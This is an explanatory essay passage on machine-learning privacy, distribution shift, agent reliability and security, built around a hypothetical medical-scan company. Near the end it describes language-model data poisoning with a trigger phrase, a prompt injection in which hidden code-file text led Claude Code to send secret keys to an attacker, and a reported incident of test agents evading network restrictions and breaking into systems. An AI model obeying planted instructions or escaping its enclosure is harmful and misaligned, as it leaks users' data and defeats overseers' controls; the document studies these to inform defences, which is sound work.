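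Some of this cost may be unnecessary. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that private training protects against someone who holds the model's parameters, while most users of a commercial service see only its outputs. This is a fair point about a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, unless someone steals the parameters. It does not apply to VaultGemma, which anyone can download, or to the scan company, which sends its model file to every customer.

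### Other ways to protect the data

Removing duplicates from training data takes little compute and should help a lot, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text, but it doesn't protect a record that appears only once. Developers can also delete personal details before training, and in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks them. But a description such as "the teacher whose house burned down" can identify someone without including a name or number. Google filtered certain personal information out of Gemma 2's training data, and the model still memorised detectable amounts of text, though not necessarily personal text.

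Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. In the usual version, each of the five hospitals would train on its own scans and send the company only the parameter changes, which the company would average. But the shared model still minimises a loss over all the scans, so it can memorise them just as before and needs differential privacy as well.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. It moves more of the work from phones to protected hardware on Google's servers, and outsiders can verify the privacy guarantee. Models now train faster and are more accurate than under the previous system, with smaller privacy budgets. Part of the gain comes from not having to wait for phones to become available. Better engineering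 can evidently reduce the speed and accuracy lost to privacy protection, at least in this application.

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The sure way is to retrain the model without those data, but this would use 900 kWh each time a patient asked the scan company to remove a record. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, presents unlearning that needs less computation than retraining as essential for complying with the European right to be forgotten. However, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that an adversary could tell unlearned models from models retrained without the data. The methods therefore did not achieve their goal, although a detectable difference does not necessarily expose the record. Unlearning also does not undo leaks that have already happened.

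### Is a record the right thing to protect?

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects that differential privacy assumes each record corresponds to a piece of private information, when in text the same information is often spread across many records. Suppose a woman tells her friends that she is pregnant, and they mention it in 30 emails. If each email is a separate record, a model can learn the fact from all 30 together while still meeting the privacy guarantee for each one. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

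Protecting all of one user's data together would be better, and Sinha and McKenna recommend it where developers can match data to users. It would cover everything the woman wrote herself, but not what 30 other users wrote about her. People also judge privacy by context. She may be happy for her doctor to know something but not her employer, and developers can't specify that preference by choosing a value of ε.

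This is a serious objection to relying on differential privacy alone for emails, chats or web pages. It is weaker for medical scans, where each record clearly belongs to one patient, but the company still has to choose whether the guarantee covers each scan or each patient. If a patient has three scans in the data, a guarantee of ε = 2 per scan weakens to ε = 6 for the patient, and a 1% suspicion could rise to 80%. The company should therefore set its privacy limit per patient.

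## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

The scan company could meet its limits on energy and privacy and still sell a model that misdiagnoses patients. The model's 94% accuracy was measured on scans that resemble its training scans, and the next hospital's scans may differ.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can lower overall accuracy even if the model remains just as accurate on each kind of scan. Suppose a model is right on 97% of scans from fixed machines and 67% of scans from portable ones. If one scan in ten is portable, its overall accuracy is 94%. At a hospital where half the scans are portable, it is 82%. The company can calculate this effect in advance, but not the effect at a hospital whose scanners or patients appear nowhere in its data, like the one where *WILDS* measured a drop of 23 points.

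*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of these failures have a common cause, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on familiar data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Training rewards any rule that lowers the loss, even one that doctors would reject.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

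| Test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is much higher than the score at either hospital. This is possible because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH, so a model can rank the combined set well by identifying where each X-ray came from. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore seems to reflect an inflated test score more than unusually poor performance in Indiana.

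To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the other's pneumonia rate, the model scored higher on the combined test than when the rates were equal, but it did no better on the Indiana data. Those data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the Indiana scores are imprecise (the score of 0.815 has a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885).

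In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19. The models were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on others, and could pick up on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

### Underspecification

The pneumonia shortcut raised the test score, but sometimes models with and without a shortcut score the same, as the company's two candidates did. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

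They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The team then ran stress tests, which check a model under specific conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. (Changes that an attacker designs to cause errors are a separate problem.)

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
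|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered ones, so a developer could not have used it to find the better copies. But the seed made little difference on ObjectNet, where all the copies did badly. Underspecification explains why some models fail more than others, but explains much less of the average drop in accuracy.

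The team found the same pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from their training data. The team also compared skin-disease models, but most of the variation across skin types could have been due to chance.

Later work has found larger effects in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, with a different random seed each time. The six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group,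 varied by 4.68 points across the six models.

Language models look more stable, at least on standard tests. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models and found that accuracy was generally consistent across models of the same size trained with different random seeds. In the two exceptions, the loss jumped suddenly during training, which a developer would notice. But the image classifiers also agreed closely on standard tests.

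A comparison between two single models may therefore be a comparison between two seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation increases the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. The scan company could train six copies of its large network and stress-test each one, but this would use 5,400 kWh.

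### Changing the training data

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples while keeping the original labels. The company might randomly change each scan's colour and brightness, for example. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

where t is an alteration drawn at random from a set T that the developer chooses, and 𝔼 means the average over those alterations. If each hospital's scans have a characteristic tint, randomising the colour makes the tint useless as a clue to where a scan came from.

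*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as removing features, and notes that this helps if the developer is lucky enough to remove the misleading ones. Augmentation can also remove useful features. If diseased tissue stains darker, randomising the brightness makes the disease harder to detect. Altering existing scans also can't reliably show what a rare tumour looks like in a patient group that none of the hospitals treats.

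### Minimising the worst group's loss

Another approach is to change how much each hospital counts. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the $n_g$ training scans from hospital g. Ordinary training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

so each hospital counts in proportion to its number of scans. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss at whichever hospital has the highest:

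$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

No mixture of the hospitals can have a higher loss than the worst single hospital. Group DRO therefore prepares the model for any change in the proportions of scans from the five hospitals, but not for a sixth hospital whose scans are unlike any mixture of the others.

Suppose now that the fifth hospital is small and supplied only 800 of the 80,000 training scans, while the other four supplied 19,800 each. The large hospitals' scanners produce a shading pattern that helps to detect disease, but the same pattern is misleading at the small hospital. Let w, from 0 to 1, be how heavily the model relies on the pattern, and let the losses be (again, invented)

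$$L_{\text{large}}=0.2+0.1(1-w)^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{small}}=0.2+0.9w^2$$

| | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each hospital | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the pattern, w | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Loss at each large hospital | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Loss at the small hospital | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Average loss over all scans | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Under ordinary training, the model's loss at the small hospital is higher than the 0.69 it would get by answering "50%" for every scan. This barely affects the average loss because only one scan in a hundred comes from there. Group DRO raises the small hospital's weight during training until its loss no longer exceeds the others', which in this example takes a weight of 25% instead of 1%. The average loss rises, so somebody has to decide whether to accept slightly worse results for most patients to avoid terrible results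 for a few.

### Does group DRO work?

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three tasks with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model identifies blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

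At first, group DRO did little good. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which makes the training loss nearly zero in every group and leaves the method with nothing to improve. On CelebA, both methods got only 41.1% right in the worst group. Group DRO did much better when the team stopped training early, before the network could fit everything:

| Task | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average / worst group |
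|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

These gains shrink when ordinary training gets the same tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings). Ordinary training then reached 79.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, against 86.9% for group DRO, and the two were nearly equal on Waterbirds. Group DRO still led by ten points on MultiNLI.

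Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training and 80.5% for group DRO. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 78.8%, and training was seven times faster. A developer should probably try this first, unless the smallest group is so small that almost no examples would be left.

All these methods depend heavily on knowing which group each validation example belongs to. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Change is Hard* that developers can partly make up for missing group labels by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class (for the scan company, either diseased or healthy scans). On six datasets, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice on average, while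 choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short.

Very small groups also make validation scores unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several corrections, including group DRO, on datasets where most minority groups had just two examples. Validation scores were much too optimistic and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings, since a poor model can get two examples right by luck.

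The evidence is less favorable for groups missing from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, each time testing on a kind of image absent from training, such as cartoons or photographs from a new location. Carefully tuned ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, group DRO averaged 65.5%, and the best method averaged 67.2%. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods helped with misleading correlations and rare classes, but not with unseen groups. Models with better worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive results were false alarms.

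Researchers still use group DRO where they know the groups in advance. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models, treating levels of difficulty as groups. The scan company could reasonably use it to protect the small hospital, but has little reason to expect it to help at a sixth hospital.

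### How reliable are AI agents?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task under the same conditions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires research on the web and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task t, and T is the number of tasks, their measure of consistency is

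$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and as 0.04 if the agent succeeds three times out of five. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that completes every task three times out of five scores 0.04. The first is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

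For predictability, the team asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. If $c_i$ is its stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

$$P=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where N is the number of answers. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task. The team also measured two parts of predictability separately. Calibration is whether agents succeed 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. Discrimination is whether they are more confident when they succeed than when they fail. An agent that completes 60% of tasks and always gives its confidence as 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not help anyone decide which results to check.

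Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, mostly improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

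These results cover only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and the newest models tested were from mid-2026. Other studies from 2026 also find large differences between runs:

- *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times per task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so on about 42% the result depended on the run.
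- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for the most stable model and 46% for the least stable. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average score hardly moved.
- *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls fail or respond slowly. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three tries barely changed, but the share they completed all three times dropped sharply.

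Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Their own formula implies a somewhat stronger link between the two. Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, an agent with accuracy a must have a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Capability therefore brings consistency on tasks that agents have nearly mastered, but it guarantees very little on harder ones, and people tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

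### Would larger and more varied training solve the problem?

There is good evidence that larger models and more training data help. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection of images. It got 55.5% of pixelated images right, compared with 19.7% for the smaller one. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the initial training data became larger and more diverse. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that large language models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while small ones never did.

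But models with very broad training still have problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from questions about real images. The best of 15 large models that handle images and text answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. The models usually do better than this, because the questions came from GPT-4o's errors. Newer models may well do better too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, depended strongly on how often the concepts in an image had appeared together in its training data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models and reached the conclusion in its title.

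Variety in training data seems to matter more than quantity. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar clean recordings, the differences between seeds grew by 37%. Those differences mostly shrank when the team expanded the data to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings. In SpuriVerse, further training on varied examples of misleading correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement apparently extended to kinds of correlation that the model had not trained on.

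More varied data can also give a model new shortcuts. In the pneumonia study, adding a second hospital system did this because the two systems had such different rates of pneumonia. If the scan company recruits 50 more hospitals, it should check whether disease rates differ between them and balance the data if they do. It should also test the model on each new customer's own scans before doctors rely on it, and again whenever the hospital replaces its scanners.

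## Can a learned system be made secure by design?

A hospital that replaces its scanners may accidentally change the input to a scan company's model. Most accidental changes are typical ones, so average accuracy is a reasonable guide to the damage they do. A clinic that earns money from each treatment might deliberately alter healthy patients' scans until the model reports disease. An attacker like this looks for the worst change available, and average accuracy gives little idea of how much damage that change can do.

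Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a scan's 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get the log-odds of disease, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. It gives a healthy scan a 10% probability of disease. If every pixel becomes randomly lighter or darker by 3% of the range from black to white, the changes mostly cancel out. They typically shift the log-odds by about 0.03, so the probability stays near 10%. An attacker who knows the weights can make changes of the same size but choose their directions so that each one raises the log-odds. Together they add 3 to the log-odds and raise the probability to 69%, though a doctor might see no difference between the two scans.

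Learned systems have three main weaknesses of this kind, and each comes from a design choice:

- Altered inputs: training fits the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" to average data, so the boundary can pass very close to an ordinary scan. Researchers call inputs that exploit this adversarial examples.
- Poisoned training data: developers collect data from open sources, so outsiders can add examples that teach the model something harmful.
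- Planted instructions: an assistant receives its user's request and the documents it reads through one channel, so a document's author can include text that the model treats as a request. This is also known as prompt injection.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by training on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over alterations:

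$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here δ is an alteration, and S is the set of alterations that the designer wants the model to withstand, such as those that change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training uses the worst alteration it can find for each scan, whereas data augmentation alters scans at random.

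Finding that alteration takes most of the computation. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the algorithm approximates it with several gradient steps that change the scan instead of the parameters. Each step runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. Ordinary training does this once per update, while training with a ten-step attack does it 11 times, according to *SORA* (2026). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the increase in computation at a factor of nine, presumably lower than 11 because the attack steps do not need gradients for the parameters. With nine times the computation, the company's 900 kWh training run would use about 8,100 kWh.

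Models have become much harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack. The best model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers 186 adversarially trained models, reaches 75%. These are the most robust models on three datasets:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
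|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the table may understate what is now possible. The last column also overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more data. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

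More computing power would improve accuracy under attack only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because some alterations make an image's original label wrong. In a small trial, people's answers also differed from the original labels on about 10% of the attacked images for this reason.

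### Certificates

A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attacks the tester tried, and many defences that withstood the known attacks later failed against stronger ones. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a way to do this for any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class gets at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

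$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with black as 0 and white as 1.

The method works because most of the noisy copies that a slightly altered image could produce could also have come from the original, which limits how much the alteration can change the vote. Suppose the scan company uses σ = 0.5 and its model calls 99% of the noisy copies healthy. With two classes, $p_B$ is 1%, and R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. An alteration of length 1 could at worst cut the healthy vote from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority.

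A larger σ can certify larger alterations, but the noise also hides details that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Correct and certified | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods improved on this by removing the noise from each copy before classifying it, according to *LipNeXt* (2026).

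None of the radii above is large enough to cover the ImageNet attacks in the earlier table. Those attacks may change every pixel by 4 brightness levels, which on a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours comes to a length of about 6. By comparison, an alteration of length 1 could change a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. The certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, and it does not apply to large changes such as swapping one patient's scan for another's. Because the votes are a sample, the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

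Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 runs per image as its standard and offers a substitute that needs 51, including the runs that choose the answer. At a radius of 0.14, the substitute approved 56% of images, while the full method certified 70%.

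The guarantee that is easier to obtain is that, on average over many future images, at most 5% should have an answer that an attacker has changed and the check still approves. If attackers can choose which patients' scans to alter, they can concentrate on the images where the check fails, and the average no longer protects any particular patient. The scan company might do better to have each scanner digitally sign its images, so that hospitals can detect later alterations of any size. This would not stop someone who controls the scanner.

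### Poisoned training data

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker could not easily supply 0.1% of a huge dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training text.

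A likely reason is that clean documents never contain the phrase, so adding more of them does not train the model to unlearn the response. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team fine-tuned two existing models, even with 100 times as much clean data.

These results show that relying on dilution is unsafe, but not that anyone could plant a dangerous behaviour in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

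Filtering still helps. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents at random, an attacker has to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through. Knowing where the data came from helps more. This is easier for the scan company than for the developer of a language model, because the scan company has contracts with five hospitals.

### Planted instructions

Computers once had a similar problem, in which attackers could send data that a machine would run as code. Operating systems therefore began to mark regions of memory as either writable or executable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that language models have no widely adopted equivalent.

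Developers can train a model to give priority to trusted instructions, or mark untrusted text with special symbols. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that some risk remains as long as trusted and untrusted text share one context. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that preventing every attack is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks could become, and because it covers only the model, it does not rule out protection by the surrounding software.

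*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one, text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. In all eleven attacks, information went somewhere it should not have.

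The best-known proposal for separating the two channels is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to send a patient's report to the specialist named in a letter. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the doctor's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, extract the specialist's name, look up the address, send the report.
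2. A quarantined model reads the letter and returns the name. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and it can block the action or ask the doctor.

CaMeL guarantees that nothing in the letter can add a step to the program or change which tools it uses, even if the model fails to resist manipulation. The letter can still supply a false name, and then the report's safety depends on the policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, a modest drop from 84% for an undefended system.

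CaMeL has other limits. Somebody has to write the policies, and users who face too many requests for approval may stop reading them. A letter can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary. CaMeL also handles tasks such as "do what this email asks" poorly, because the privileged model cannot plan steps it is not allowed to read.

### Work after CaMeL

The split between a privileged and a quarantined model predates CaMeL. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the split to an informal proposal called the Dual LLM pattern, and tests a defence that starts later, once an agent has proposed an action.

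*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an assistant's security by comparing it with an imaginary assistant that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant is relatively secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. A stricter guarantee, noninterference, would forbid untrusted text from having any influence on what the assistant does. Dongol points out that this is too strong, because a useful assistant has to act on what it reads. He used proof software to establish or refute relative security for several designs, including ones with two models.

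This standard is more realistic, but it doesn't protect a user from a bad plan. If the plan is to send a report to whatever address a letter contains, an attacker can put their own address in the letter, and even a model that ignores every planted instruction will send the report there.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two further obstacles. The first is that policies have to be exact, but people state their wishes in phrases such as "do not share sensitive data", and a language model may make mistakes when translating these into rules. The second is that labels spread. If a model reads a confidential record and an untrusted public web page together, its output has to carry both labels, since nobody can tell which source influenced which word. After a few steps, everything is labeled both confidential and untrusted, and the interpreter has to block nearly everything or allow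 exceptions.

### Databases that learn

Planted instructions are a well-known problem, but a learned component can also create a leak that nobody has looked for. Some databases now use machine learning internally to run faster, which can weaken security even though the answers to queries stay the same. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined nine kinds of learned component and attacked three published systems.

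BAO, which Microsoft uses in production, learns from past queries how to run new ones quickly. A query it has recently processed therefore often takes a different amount of time from one it hasn't. In a hospital, someone with no right to see a colleague's work might infer from this difference that the colleague had just searched for a certain diagnosis. In tests, such inferences were often uncertain. For a quarter of the 167 test queries, an attacker who concluded that someone had run the query was right more than 90% of the time, but detected only about 24% of the cases in which someone had.

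ALEX is an index, the part of a database that finds records. It is faster on average than older indexes, but it has much weaker limits on how much memory new entries can use. A user who chose entries to exploit this crashed it in 14 seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and in 12 to 15 minutes on one with 512 GB. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) later found that harmful entries planted in advance had little lasting effect on ALEX, but attackers who kept interacting with it caused sustained slowdowns.

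PGM, another index, has good proven limits on its worst-case performance, but it still leaked information. Users who timed lookups of only their own records could tell how other people's records were distributed, because the index adapts its shape to everyone's records. At one setting, a lookup took 240 nanoseconds with one distribution and 194 with another. A conventional index took about 185 with both.

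Schuster and colleagues observe that designers of learned systems often analyse worst-case performance but never the new paths that information can take. PGM shows why a worst-case performance analysis cannot replace an analysis of those paths. The leak is also hard to remove, because making every query take the same time would cancel the speed gain that justified using machine learning. Differential privacy might reduce the leak, but nobody had measured how it would affect the performance of these systems.

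### Monitoring and patching instead

Many developers would rather watch for attacks and fix weaknesses as they appear, and they have some good reasons. Most inputs are not attacks, and a robust image model is less accurate on these ordinary inputs. Monitoring also lets developers respond to attacks that the designer never put in the set S. Against poisoning, the defender has the advantage of acting after the attacker, and can inspect both the data and the finished model.

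Guarantees also depend on people building the system correctly. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents being tested with some safeguards switched off got around network restrictions by using a shared service for downloading software. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Sceptics take such cases as evidence that capable agents will escape any enclosure, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this enclosure was incomplete, because the shared service could make outside connections on the agents' behalf. This diagnosis is fair, but a developer who had overlooked the service would have believed the guarantee, and only monitoring could have shown that it was false.

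Attackers adapt to monitoring. ALEX could block any user whose entries consume unusual amounts of memory, but an attacker could slow down, mix in ordinary requests or open more accounts. If the monitor is itself a language model, an attacker can fool it along with the model it monitors. Fixed rules have an advantage because tightening one does not reopen a hole that an earlier rule closed, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input.

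The value of a guarantee depends on the weakness and on whether the damage can be undone. For altered images, current guarantees cover such small changes that monitoring and restricting access to the images will usually achieve more. An operator can restart and fix a crashed index, but nobody can recall a patient's record once an assistant has sent it to a stranger. An assistant with access to records therefore needs a fixed rule about which addresses may receive them, regardless of what monitoring detects.

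## Do accurate models have to be opaque?

A fixed rule about who may receive a patient's record is easy to check, because anyone can read it. The scan company's large neural network is a file of millions of numbers, and a doctor can't find out why a scan scored 0.9 by reading them.

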